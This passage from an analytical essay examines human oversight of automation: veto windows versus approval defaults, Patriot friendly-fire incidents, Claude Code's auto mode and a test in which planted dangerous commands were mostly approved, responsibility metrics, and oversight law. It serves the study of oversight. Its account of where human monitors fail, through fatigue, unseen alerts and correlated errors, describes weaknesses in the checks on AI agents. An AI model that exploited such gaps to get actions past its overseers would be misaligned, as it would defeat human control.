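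In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents strongly preferred automation that could not act without their explicit approval, most often because they wanted to keep control. They shifted towards letting it act on its own when they were short of time, had a heavy workload or thought the task less critical. It is sensible to accept a veto window for a less critical task. Accepting one because of time pressure or a heavy workload is understandable, since approving things takes attention that a busy pilot does not have, but a busy pilot is also the one most likely to stay silent because he has not looked. Of the pilots surveyed, 78.2% said that automation had surprised them at least once.

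### The Patriot batteries in Iraq

The US Army's Patriot system, which shoots down aircraft and missiles, can run in a semi-automatic mode, where an operator must order each launch, or an automatic mode, where it fires at targets that meet its criteria unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot software had classified it as a missile that homes in on radar. The battery's crew believed they were under attack, had about a minute to decide, and fired. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. It also found that the crew's training had focused on recognising generic threats. The crew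 made the decision to launch, but they relied on the software's classification of the target.

On 2 April 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes the incident in *Army of None* (2018). The crew's screens showed what looked like an incoming ballistic missile, but there was none. An officer ordered the crew to ready their launchers to prepare for an attack. Because the battery was in automatic mode, it fired once the launchers were ready. On this account, nobody gave an order to shoot. The crew's failure to block the launch had the effect of approval, although they did not know they were being asked for it.

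The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. It found that the system's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control. Its published findings, like those of the British inquiry, concerned equipment, procedures and training, and it did not call for punishing the crews. No court martial of a crew member is on the public record, though the army may have reprimanded soldiers privately.

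The Patriot crews do not seem to have become moral crumple zones, at least in the official accounts. This may be because they had followed their procedures, whereas Vasquez had broken a company rule. Another possible reason is that the army had trained the crews, written the procedures and chosen the automatic mode, so punishing a crew would have drawn attention to the army's decisions. A private company's supervisor doesn't have this protection if outsiders see only the log.

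### From approving each step to interrupting

AI agents have brought the choice between approval and veto to ordinary office work. These programs use an AI model to carry out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running commands. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, originally asked its user to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

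Anthropic studied how users' habits change with experience. According to *Measuring agent autonomy*, jc-aiwiki's summary of the study, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 or more did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work the agent does between two messages from the user), compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times.

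These users seem to be moving from being in the loop to being on the loop. They may be interrupting more because they have learned when to step in, but a simpler explanation is that someone who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing, while someone who has switched off the prompts can only interrupt. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reposted in The Greek Courier, also cautions that because approval was the default, some of the shift may come from users configuring the product to suit their preferences.

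Giving up approvals loses little oversight if people were approving requests without checking them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests to run individual actions. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not show carelessness. To test for carelessness, Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a programming exercise and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

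The test probably understates how carefully people guard their own work, since the testers used a practice environment and had nothing of their own at stake. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that people can do without approvals, which slow its product down. Even so, the result fits what Olson and Sarter found with pilots. If the commands had been real, the log would have correctly recorded a human's approval in 86% of cases, but that record would have been almost worthless as evidence that the human had judged the command safe.

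Users behave differently when Claude Code asks them to approve a plan for a whole task, rejecting 39% of plans. Part of the difference may be that users reject plans that are unsatisfactory but not dangerous. But users also see plans less often, and plans describe the work at a level they can judge, so approving a plan is likely to mean more than approving one command in a long series.

Since August 2026, new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have run in "auto mode" unless the user had already chosen another setting. In this mode, a separate automated check reviews each action and blocks those it considers risky. Claude Code returns to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. In the same test, the check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, which seems a clear improvement on a tired human. Auto mode is not a veto window, because it doesn't announce each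 action in advance and give the user a deadline to object. But a user who never changes the setting has accepted auto mode by doing nothing, much as a supervisor in a veto window accepts a single action.

A user who wants to keep watch will struggle to follow what the agent is doing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a rapid stream of reasoning, tool choices and plans that users often cannot keep up with. Passi and Singh (2026) observed researchers testing agents in a computational biology laboratory. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, they argue that a pause button does not help unless users can tell what the agent has done and when to pause it.

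### Is letting it happen better than doing it?

A supervisor who says nothing during a veto window might expect less blame than one who presses "approve", because people usually judge a harmful failure to act less harshly than a harmful act. Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Jonathan Baron tested this in *Omission and Commission in Judgment and Choice* (1991). In one of their stories, John, a tennis player, wants his opponent to fall ill before a match and knows that the opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a restaurant's salad dressing. In one ending John recommends the dressing, and in the other the opponent orders it himself while John says nothing. Most participants thought that recommending it was worse, although John wanted the same result in both endings.

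People have at least two reasons for drawing this distinction. If John had not been at the restaurant, his opponent would still have ordered the dressing in the second ending, so John's silence seems less of a cause. Outside such stories, failing to act often results from ignorance or distraction, and it is hard to prove that someone meant to let a harm happen. Both reasons apply to Owen. The software would have cut the circuit without him, and nobody can tell from the log whether he meant to allow it.

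But people distinguish less between harmful acts and omissions when a person's role carries responsibility for others, as Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron found in *Social Roles and the Moral Judgement of Acts and Omissions* (1996). People may blame a bather less for letting a stranger drown than for pushing him in, but for a lifeguard, who has a duty to act, that difference is very small.

Appointing a supervisor creates such a role. If an engineer from another department saw the notice about circuit 22 on Owen's screen and said nothing, people would probably judge her less harshly than Owen, whose job was to respond to it. This may explain why participants in the hospital experiment held a nurse nearly as responsible for failing to step in as for authorising the AI's decision. Replacing approval with a veto turned the nurse's act into an omission, but the nurse still had a duty to the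 patient.

It is fair to withhold the leniency usually given to omissions only if the supervisor could have done the duty. A lifeguard can normally reach a swimmer in time, and Owen can check a list in half an hour, but Marta's job title gave her a duty without the means to carry it out. The company cannot claim that leniency, because someone there acted by deciding that an unanswered alert would lead to a power cut.

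### How responsible the supervisor feels

Unlike observers, who judge supervisors by their role, supervisors may judge themselves by the choices they had. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone that ran into trouble, such as bad weather, in ten short videos. Each time, participants saw six possible responses and had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out responses that it classed as unsafe, leaving some groups with six to choose from and others with four, two or one. In the last video, every response led to a crash.

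Participants who could select only one response felt less responsible than everyone else, and felt they had known less and contributed less to the crash. Whether the others had two, four or six responses made no significant difference. Nobody could have prevented the crash in the last video, yet people with more than one option felt more responsible. Their sense of responsibility seems to have depended on the choice they appeared to have, whether or not it could have changed anything.

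The paper is inconsistent on two points. Its results list 22, 11, 6 and 11 occasions on which participants rejected every response, a total of 50, but its discussion gives 44. Either figure is under 2% of the 2,800 reported decisions, so the discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion that people rarely rejected everything. More importantly, according to the abstract, participants' judgments of the AI's responsibility did not differ between the groups, but the results report a statistically significant difference. The study therefore cannot settle whether people who lost their choice shifted responsibility to the AI.

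The study also did not include a drone that would act if the participant stayed silent. A supervisor with a veto window might feel less responsible than these participants did because they pressed nothing, or more responsible if they later learned that one click would have prevented the harm.

The findings suggest that a company can easily make its supervisors feel responsible by giving them a second option, whether or not it is useful. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to do this, and argue that such "pseudo-choices" should not satisfy legal requirements for human oversight. Marta's cancel button is close to being a pseudo-choice.

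## How much control does a veto window give?

Marta's cancel button worked, yet she had almost no control over which streets lost power. Owen had the same button and much more control. One way to measure the difference is to ask what share of the harmful actions each of them would stop. That share, the control that the window gives, is the chance of getting through every step of the veto window:

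control = P(seen) × P(understood in time, if seen) × P(veto takes effect, if issued)

where P stands for probability and all three probabilities refer to harmful actions only. Deciding to object belongs to the second factor, so a supervisor who recognises an error but is afraid to press the button counts as not having understood it in time.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that catching an AI system's errors depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is of identifying them, and how well the available interventions work. Several of the failures listed in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) affect these factors. Delayed notification makes errors harder to detect, too little reaction time and incomprehensible outputs make the overseer less able to identify them, and giving the overseer too little power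 makes interventions less effective.

Because the factors multiply, one weak factor limits the supervisor's overall control. If she sees 30% of the announcements, she can stop at most 30% of the errors, however well her employer trains her.

The formula also leaves out what happens after the veto. Chiodo and colleagues call it "trivial monitoring" when the human can stop the machine but cannot otherwise influence what it computes. One advantage of stopping over correcting is that the supervisor only has to recognise a mistake, not know the right answer. But the machine's next choice may be just as bad, as with Marta's circuits.

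### Twenty wrong isolations

Suppose a hospital group runs software that monitors its network for intruders. When the software detects a possible intruder on a computer, it announces that it will isolate the computer, cutting it off from the network so that the attack can't spread. An analyst on duty can veto this. Over a year, the software announces 10,000 isolations, 20 of them wrong. A wrong isolation might cut off the computer that a pharmacy uses to check prescriptions.

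Suppose the analyst has ten seconds, sees 30% of the alerts and understands 20% of those she sees. Every veto she issues takes effect, and she never vetoes a correct isolation. Her control is 0.30 × 0.20 × 1 = 0.06, so on average she stops 1.2 of the 20 errors. The other 18.8 go ahead, including 14 she never saw, and the log marks them all "not vetoed".

If she has thirty minutes, sees 95% of the alerts and understands 70% of those, her control rises to 66.5% and she stops 13.3 errors. If one veto in five arrived too late to prevent the isolation, she would stop only 10.6.

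The formula doesn't include the delay that a longer window adds to correct isolations. If the software waits the full thirty minutes each time, intruders get a total of 4,990 extra hours on the network across the 9,980 correct isolations. With a ten-second window, the total is under 28 hours.

Suppose the hospital group keeps the ten seconds but holds each isolation unless the analyst approves it. She still sees 30% of the alerts, refuses the errors she understands, and approves everything else she sees. Of the six errors she sees, she refuses 1.2 and approves 4.8. The 14 errors she never sees no longer go ahead, because nobody approves them. But she also misses 70% of the correct isolations, so 6,986 of them wait while an attack may continue.

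| Arrangement | Wrong isolations that go ahead | Cost to the correct isolations |
|---|---|---|
| Ten seconds, execute-unless-vetoed | 18.8 | All start ten seconds late |
| Thirty minutes, execute-unless-vetoed | 6.7 | All start thirty minutes late |
| Ten seconds, hold-unless-approved | 4.8 | 6,986 wait until somebody looks |
| Thirty minutes, hold-unless-approved | 5.7 | 499 wait until somebody looks |

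Changing the default prevents more errors here than making the window 180 times longer. The analyst is no more skilled or attentive than before and understands the same 1.2 errors, so the improvement comes entirely from the alerts she misses.

In the last row, more time lets slightly more errors through. With thirty minutes the analyst sees nearly every alert, so she approves more of the errors she does not understand, which the default would have held back. This assumes she approves whatever she cannot judge. If she refused those isolations instead, no wrong ones would go ahead under the ten-second approval rule, but she would approve only about 599 of the 9,980 correct ones, and the software would be nearly useless.

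She faces a similar choice when she can only veto. If she vetoed every alert she saw and did not understand, the ten-second window would stop six errors instead of 1.2, but she would also block about 2,395 correct isolations. A supervisor who vetoed everything she saw would harm the hospitals even more, yet she would score better on the formula than a careful colleague. Any figure for control therefore needs a second figure for the correct actions that the supervisor prevents or delays.

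Both defaults cause mistakes, and the better one depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. With a ten-second window, switching from execute-unless-vetoed to hold-unless-approved prevents 14 wrong isolations and delays 6,986 correct ones, or 499 for each error prevented. The ratio is the same whether the analyst misses 10% or 90% of the alerts, because the unseen alerts contain the same mixture of right and wrong as the rest. So the hospital group should hold unseen isolations only if a wrong one does at least 499 times as much harm as a delay to a correct one. That is unlikely for an ordinary office computer, but it might be true of a machine that controls ventilators. The group could also divide the isolations into classes and authorise some of them in advance, which is called pre-delegation.

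A company could measure these percentages by planting errors and counting how many a supervisor stops. Anthropic's test did this with dangerous commands, but its refusal rate doesn't distinguish testers who approved a command without reading it from those who read it but didn't recognise the danger. A company needs to know the difference, because a louder alert helps only when supervisors aren't reading the commands.

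### How much of the outcome comes from the human?

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, measure how much of what a human and a machine do together is uniquely determined by the human. They call this the human's causal responsibility.

The measure uses entropy, which is the average uncertainty about what will happen, counted in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero. For a set of possible outcomes with probabilities p, the entropy H is −Σ p log₂ p. If Z is the action that is finally carried out and Y is everything the machine detected, concluded and chose, then

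human responsibility = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

The numerator is the uncertainty about the action that remains once one knows everything about the machine, and Douer and Meyer attribute this uncertainty to the human. The result is 0 if the machine's output completely determines the action and 1 if the action is independent of that output.

Suppose a machine recommends "isolate" half the time and "leave alone" the other half, and a human makes the final decision. If she always follows the recommendation, anyone who knows it knows her decision, and her responsibility is 0%. If she ignores the machine and tosses a coin, her responsibility is 100%. If she follows nine in ten recommendations of each kind, knowing the recommendation still leaves 0.47 of the original one bit of uncertainty about her decision, so her responsibility is 47%. The result is the same whether she was right or wrong to reject the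 other tenth.

Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets while an operator decides whether to fire. They assumed a perfectly rational operator who knows how reliable the machine is, has some information of her own, and weighs costs as the designers do. The better the machine is at telling targets from non-targets, the more she should rely on it and the smaller her share of responsibility. Her share falls below 20% when the machine is more than twice as good as she is at telling them apart, and is close to zero when it is more than three times as good. If she and the designers weigh the costs of mistakes very differently, she should rely on the machine less, and her share rises even if the machine is much better than she is.

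Their calculation gives the same responsibility to an operator in the loop and an operator on the loop, because the model ignores time. An operator who always manages to decide will reach the same decision whether she has to press a button to approve or to veto. In the network example, the two defaults differ only in what happens to alerts that the analyst does not answer, so the model leaves out the entire difference between them.

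The network example also shows that the measure cannot replace the three-factor formula. Suppose the software also examined 10,000 other computers and left them alone, and the analyst had no say over those. With a ten-second window, her responsibility is below 0.1% under execute-unless-vetoed and about 72% under hold-unless-approved, although she understands the same number of errors in both cases. Nearly all of the difference comes from 7,000 alerts that she never saw. Under hold-unless-approved, her inattention decides what happens to those computers, and the measure counts this as a human contribution.

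Douer and Meyer's measure would assign only about 1% responsibility to an analyst who stopped all 20 errors and let every correct isolation through, because she would change just 20 of 20,000 outcomes. The three-factor formula would give her 100%. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. Douer and Meyer's measure shows whether the human made a difference overall. The share of errors stopped is more relevant to blame for a particular wrong isolation, which depends on whether the supervisor could have prevented the harm.

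### The cheese factory

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, tried the measure in an Israeli cheese factory. The factory has 30 milk containers, each with a sensor that alerts the control room when the container is empty. The operator then presses a button that flushes the container with detergent. About once a month, one of the sensors short-circuits and reports a full container as empty. If the operator presses the button, the detergent ruins the milk.

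The alert is right 99.975% of the time. Operators estimated they could tell from memory whether a container was empty about nine times out of ten. Even when an operator doubts an alert because they think the container still holds milk, there is a 99.8% chance that it is empty. Flushing a container that holds milk costs about 5,040 shekels on average, while going to look costs 750 shekels in lost production if the alert was right. An operator who doubts an alert therefore loses, on average, about 11 shekels by obeying it and about 748 by checking. The best policy is to obey every alert, which leaves the operator with a responsibility of zero.

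The researchers then told five people at the factory a story in which an operator obeys a false alert during a busy shift and 2,000 litres of milk go to waste. The factory's control room operator thought the operator in the story had mostly acted correctly and bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor, the chief financial officer and the quality manager held him fully responsible, and a production line worker largely agreed with them. The researchers call these answers anecdotal, which is fair for a sample of five. The answers fit the experiments on observers, who blamed people for being able to take control.

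The managers had some grounds for blaming the operator. The shift supervisor had filled the container half an hour earlier, and a full container lasts about four hours. If the operator had called him, they would have realised at once that the alert was probably false. The 99.975% figure covers all alerts, so it doesn't show how reliable an alert is when the container has just been filled. But the 30 containers produce about 144 alerts a day, and only one a month is false. To catch it by calling, the operator would have had to call his supervisor thousands of times or have a reason to suspect this particular alert.

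Douer and Meyer (2023) acknowledge in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* that an average cannot settle a dispute about one event, so they add two measures for a single decision. The first compares the human's conclusion with what she would have concluded from the machine's information alone and from her own information alone. The closer her conclusion is to the machine's, the smaller her share in forming it. The second rates how reasonable her action was given what she knew, with the best available action scoring 1. The cheese factory operator would score 1 if he knew only that an alert had arrived.

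When a system both decides and acts, as when a car brakes by itself, Douer and Meyer set the human's contribution to zero. A veto window is harder to classify. If Owen never saw the notice about circuit 22, the software decided alone, and zero seems the right measure of his contribution, although he may deserve blame for not looking. If he read the notice and chose not to intervene, his choice decided the outcome, and an investigator should ask how reasonable it was. To tell which happened, the investigator would need more than the log, such as a record of which pages Owen opened.

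### Do people know how much they contribute?

The cheese factory calculation assumes an ideal operator. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two laboratory experiments on what real people do, with students at Tel Aviv University as participants. They acted as quality inspectors, and on each trial they saw a rectangle that represented a product and decided whether to accept or reject it. Defective products tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped, so participants could not be certain. A red or green light showed how an automated system had classified the product. Participants gained a point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good product and lost two for accepting a defective one.

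In the first experiment, half of the 60 participants judged rectangles that were hard to tell apart, and the other half judged easier ones. Everyone worked with both a weak system, which classified 69% of products correctly, and a strong one, which classified 87% correctly. In the second experiment, 30 new participants judged the hard rectangles with two strong systems. One was set to give each kind of mistake the same weight as the participants did. The other was set to miss almost no defects, so it raised many false alarms, and only about half the products it flagged were defective.

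| Rectangles | System | Predicted responsibility | Measured responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to tell apart | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Hard to tell apart | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Easier to tell apart | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Easier to tell apart | Strong | 47% | 60% |
| Hard to tell apart (second experiment) | Strong | 12% | 43% |
| Hard to tell apart (second experiment) | Strong, with many false alarms | 73% | 85% |

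The predictions were mostly close, and people took more responsibility when they were good at the task or the system was poor. The predictions were far off when participants with the hard rectangles had a strong system. Those participants should have left nearly everything to the system, but they overrated their own judgment and kept stepping in, as did new participants in the second experiment. Participants in the first experiment did worse with the strong system than it would have done alone, so a higher human share of responsibility is not always an improvement, even when people use their influence conscientiously.

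After using each system, participants rated statements about their own part, such as whether they had relied more on the system than on their own abilities. Their average ratings closely followed their average measured responsibility, with a correlation of 0.94 across the six combinations in the table, where 1 would be a perfect match. Participants also judged another person in the same position much as they judged themselves.

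This suggests that supervisors may have a fair idea of how little they contribute, but the evidence is limited. A correlation between six averages doesn't show how accurate any one person was. Participants also learned after every decision whether they had been right, whereas a supervisor may never learn that an action she let through was a mistake. Their ratings depended more on how good they thought the system was than on what they had contributed. Their view of the system was a reliable guide in these experiments, but a supervisor who misjudges her system would probably misjudge her own part too. In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, people felt more responsible for an unavoidable crash if they had options, but they had only that one crash to judge from.

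### What the three-factor formula leaves out

The formula counts only the errors a supervisor stops, so it misses those her presence prevents. The engineers who set the thresholds for the hospital group's software may take more care if an analyst will question their mistakes. If this reduced the number of wrong isolations from 20 to 10, it would do far more good than the 1.2 vetoes. But the engineers might instead accept a higher error rate because a human is checking. With control at 6%, a rise from 20 errors to 22 would more than cancel the benefit of the window. The engineers are more likely to take care if they have to answer for each veto, and more likely to accept errors if they know only that somebody is on duty.

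Vetoes can also prevent later errors. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people retrain or redesign the system after watching it over many cases. Suppose ten of the 20 wrong isolations happen because the software mistakes the pharmacies' nightly backup for data theft, and a single veto would lead an engineer to fix the fault. If the analyst's chances of stopping each error are independent, she has a 46% chance of stopping at least one of the ten with a ten-second window, and is almost certain to with thirty minutes. Even a weak window may be worth having if somebody follows up the vetoes. The advantage is smaller where the harm is obvious, since a pharmacist who loses her connection will probably complain anyway.

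If the hospital group trains the next version of its software on the log and treats every isolation marked "not vetoed" as correct, it will include 18.8 errors among its good examples.

The most serious omission is correlated failure. The first two probabilities must describe harmful actions, but a company is likely to estimate them from ordinary ones, which are easier to find. The analyst might correctly assess 70% of a random sample of alerts in thirty minutes, but recognise only 10% of the software's errors if they come from an out-of-date list of hospital computers and she checks its decisions against the same list. She would then stop 1.9 of the 20 wrong isolations, not 13.3. Douer and Meyer's weapon calculation excludes this problem by assuming that the human and the machine use uncorrelated information, such as an object's appearance and its radar signature.

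The software's errors can also cluster when the analyst is least able to check for them. A real attack sets off hundreds of alerts at once, and the software may make most of its mistakes then, when network traffic is unusual. An analyst who sees 95% of alerts over a year might see only 10% during an attack. To measure how much control its veto window gives, a company should therefore test the analyst on mistakes the software has actually made, at the pace they arrived, with only the information she had at the time.

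## What do oversight rules ask of the supervisor, and whom do they protect?

With ten seconds for each alert, the hospital group's analyst stops 1.2 of 20 wrong isolations a year, which is a small benefit for a safety measure. The group might keep her anyway, because a regulator may require a human, patients may accept the system more easily if one is present, and somebody has to explain to a pharmacist why her computer stopped working. If a patient sues, the group's lawyers can also say that a trained person was watching.

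### Nine jobs for a human in the loop

Lawmakers who require a human in the loop rarely say which of these jobs they want that person to do. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles the human might play, and one person can fill several. Only a few of these roles require the power to change what the system does.

| Role | What the human is there to do | Needs power to change the outcome? |
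|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors, allow for unusual cases, counter bias | Yes |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it breaks down | Yes |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for decisions | No, but needs to understand them |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the person whom the decision affects | Disputed |
| Accountability | Answer for the outcome | Only if answering is to be fair |
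| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about automation | No |
| Friction | Slow the system down | No, if the system waits |
| Warm body | Keep a human job | No |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | No |

People disagree about the dignitary role. Some think a human's involvement is respectful in itself, while others think it matters only if the human does something, such as listening to the affected person's side. On accountability, Crootof and colleagues suggest that a human who is there only to absorb liability may not need any power.

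Several of the roles that need no power are legitimate. A regulator could require human approval of every stock trade to slow trading down. A law that kept drivers in automated lorries would protect their jobs, though it might also cause more accidents. The problem arises when an organisation advertises one role but equips the person for another. If the electricity company tells its customers that Marta checks every cut, it is advertising the corrective role, but it has equipped her only to be a stand-in.

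### How the law rewards a nominal supervisor

American liability rules often put the cost on whoever was closest to the decision. If a diagnostic program suggests the wrong illness and a doctor accepts it, the doctor is more likely to be liable than the developer, though the law is still unsettled. Developers therefore have a reason to sell software that advises doctors rather than software that makes the diagnosis itself. Crootof and colleagues mention one exception, a program called IDx-DR, which gives a diagnosis without a doctor and is therefore covered by malpractice insurance.

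Having a human supervisor also helps a government agency defend its decisions. In the US, people have had the most success against government algorithms by arguing that the agency did not follow a legally adequate process. Houston teachers used this argument against a secret scoring system that rated their performance. This argument is harder to make when an official has signed each decision.

But the law can also encourage an organisation to remove the human. The National Security Agency reportedly kept people away from the data it collected, reasoning that it had not carried out a search if no human looked. YouTube is said to automate the removal of videos for copyright infringement partly because a human reviewer would be expected to consider fair use. These examples suggest that organisations choose whichever arrangement exposes them to fewer legal claims. A powerless supervisor may therefore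 reflect legal caution rather than a plan to blame her.

### How oversight makes a bad system acceptable

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 documents, 23 of them passed or proposed laws. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. Green concludes from research on how people use algorithms that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies expect of them.

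Green then argues that the oversight policies do harm. Officials worry that an algorithm is inaccurate or ignores important facts, so they add a human reviewer. Their worry subsides, and the agency starts using the algorithm with the same faults. Green thinks an agency should improve or stop using an algorithm that it would not trust without frequent human corrections.

One of his examples is a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court on COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to offend again. The court let judges consult it in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion, and upheld one defendant's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green objects that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, since it can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. The human judge's discretion made the program acceptable to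 the court but did not resolve this contradiction.

Oversight also lets an agency describe its system in two ways. The Austrian Public Employment Service said its algorithm for sorting job seekers was objective and precise. When critics complained, the agency called it a mere "second opinion" for its staff to review.

Green shows how this can happen, but it is harder to know how often agencies have adopted systems they would otherwise have rejected. A weak check can also be better than none. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud, often with no human involved. According to Crootof and colleagues, an audit found that 93% of the accusations made without human review were wrong, compared with 44% of those a human had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, but the reviewers probably caught many errors. Green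 could still reply that the agency needed a different system, since nearly half of the reviewed accusations were wrong.

### Laundering a decision through a person

Suppose the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject without facing its teachers' anger. She has the power to do it herself, but she appoints a committee of colleagues who she knows will vote to abolish it. When the teachers complain, she says the committee decided.

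This example comes from Rubel, Castro and Pham's *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*. The department head hides her responsibility by mixing her decision with the committee's, much as money launderers hide the source of illegal cash by mixing it with legal income. The paper's definition of agency laundering has five conditions, and the electricity company could meet all of them.

1. The launderer is morally responsible for some area of activity. The company is responsible for deciding which streets lose power.
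2. It ensures that some other process, person or body is partly the cause of what happens. The company gives Marta a cancel button.
3. It credits that other party with qualities such as neutrality or reliability. The company tells customers that a trained supervisor checks each cut.
4. This obscures how much the launderer itself contributed. Nobody asks who chose the ten seconds.
5. As a result, it fails to account properly for what happened. After the man's death, the company says that the supervisor allowed the cut.

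Rubel and colleagues focus mainly on organisations that hide behind software, but their second condition also covers hiding behind people. The department head acts on purpose, but none of the five conditions mentions intention, so the company could meet them all while sincerely believing that Marta was a safeguard.

Whether someone is in a moral crumple zone depends on who gets the blame, whereas agency laundering depends on what the organisation tells people. If the company disclosed the ten-second limit and the out-of-date register the day after the death, it would not be laundering its decision, even if newspapers kept blaming Marta.

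### Intention or accident?

Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are stand-ins, and that designers would be reluctant to admit using someone as a liability sponge. The suspicion is reasonable, but they do not present it as a finding. Proving intent would take evidence such as an internal memo in which a manager proposes adding a supervisor to shift liability.

Organisations do use supervisors as a defence once they have them. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition error, and representatives of the three companies behind the system immediately blamed the people who had used it. The police chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated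 more carefully, but considers the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put such a system into use. The statements from the chief and the companies are good evidence of how they wanted people to see the arrest, but not of why the department had an officer review the matches.

Two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and Boeing at first blamed the pilots. Investigators then found a design flaw in MCAS, an automated flight-control system. Boeing had knowingly misled the US aviation regulator about MCAS, probably to get the aircraft approved with little extra pilot training. As a result, the pilots' training materials contained too little information about the system. Boeing's deception made the pilots easy to blame, whether or not it intended that.

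Other cases fit either explanation. After the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with another ship in 2017 and ten sailors died, the US Navy charged the captain with homicide but later dropped the charge. The helmsmen had not noticed which station controlled the steering, partly because the on-screen notice was so small. The navy then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the same system on its destroyers. It might have done this because it sincerely blamed the captain or because it was protecting its purchase. Crootof and colleagues also mention Teslas that hand control back to the driver just before a crash. This could be an attempt to make the driver responsible on paper, but a system designed to disengage when it cannot handle a situation would do the same.

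### Workers who answer for the machine

Some workers have to answer for automated decisions they could not veto. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers for about 90 minutes each. Six were doctors, five worked in banks, and five used systems that scheduled shifts, allocated resources or recommended candidates and plans.

The doctors used software that flagged problems or suggested diagnoses, but they made the final decision, and overriding the software was a normal part of their work. The bank staff had no such power. An automated system approved or refused loans, and the staff told customers the result. One banker said that refused customers ask her, not the system, for the reason. A loan officer described two friends in very similar circumstances, only one of whom got a loan. All he could tell the other was that he didn't know why. Two branch managers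 had seen applicants whose bankruptcies followed medical bills or natural disasters, but they had little opportunity to tell the system about such circumstances.

Lee and colleagues call these workers "explainers-of-record". The bank presents them as filling the justificatory role, but they lack the understanding that role requires, so they fill the interface role instead. On Kiener's account of answerability, the customers are entitled to an explanation from the people who chose the system and set its rules, and the banker can only apologise on their behalf.

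Workers in the management group were formally allowed to depart from the system's output, but doing so took effort. A recruiting director said that his team usually followed the AI's recommendation and that anyone who disagreed had to explain why. Choosing something else, he said, "feels like the decision that needs defending". At a chain where software assigned staff to their stations, someone came once a week to check that they were following it.

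The recruiting director's team works under a hold-unless-approved rule, since nobody gets the job until the team agrees. But the team must explain a refusal and not an approval, which weakens the protection the rule should give. Simmons thought that silence counts as consent only if objecting is easy, and there is similar reason to doubt an approval that is much easier to give than to withhold. Doctors may come under similar pressure from the law. Crootof and colleagues report a prediction by three other scholars that once diagnostic systems perform well enough, courts will expect doctors to follow them and will hold doctors liable for any injury if they don't.

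A duty to give reasons can be fair. A supply chain analyst complained that people who ignored the system "break everything for everyone else", and a worker who changes a shared plan should probably say why. But the recruiting director's account suggests that people had to give reasons only for rejecting a recommendation, not for following it.

The interviews support the view that these arrangements often arise by accident. Organisations had introduced the systems for productivity, efficiency or coordination, and the worker's role often emerged later. But Lee and colleagues mostly interviewed people who used the systems, not those who had bought them, so they could not rule out other motives. They also could not tell from 16 participants how common such roles are. The workers described having to explain and justify, which is a burden but is different from taking the blame for a disaster.

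### Who gets power and who gets liability

Some laws on supervision give the supervisor powers, some make her answer for the outcome, and some put the cost on the organisation that built or uses the system.

| Law | Gives the supervisor powers? | Makes the supervisor answerable? | Puts liability on a developer or deployer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rule on the pilot in command | Yes, final authority | Yes | No |
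| EU data protection law | Indirectly, because a reviewer must be able to change the decision | No | Yes, on the organisation making the decision |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes, through duties on companies | No | Fines, but no compensation for victims |
| EU Product Liability Directive | No | No | Yes, mainly on the manufacturer |
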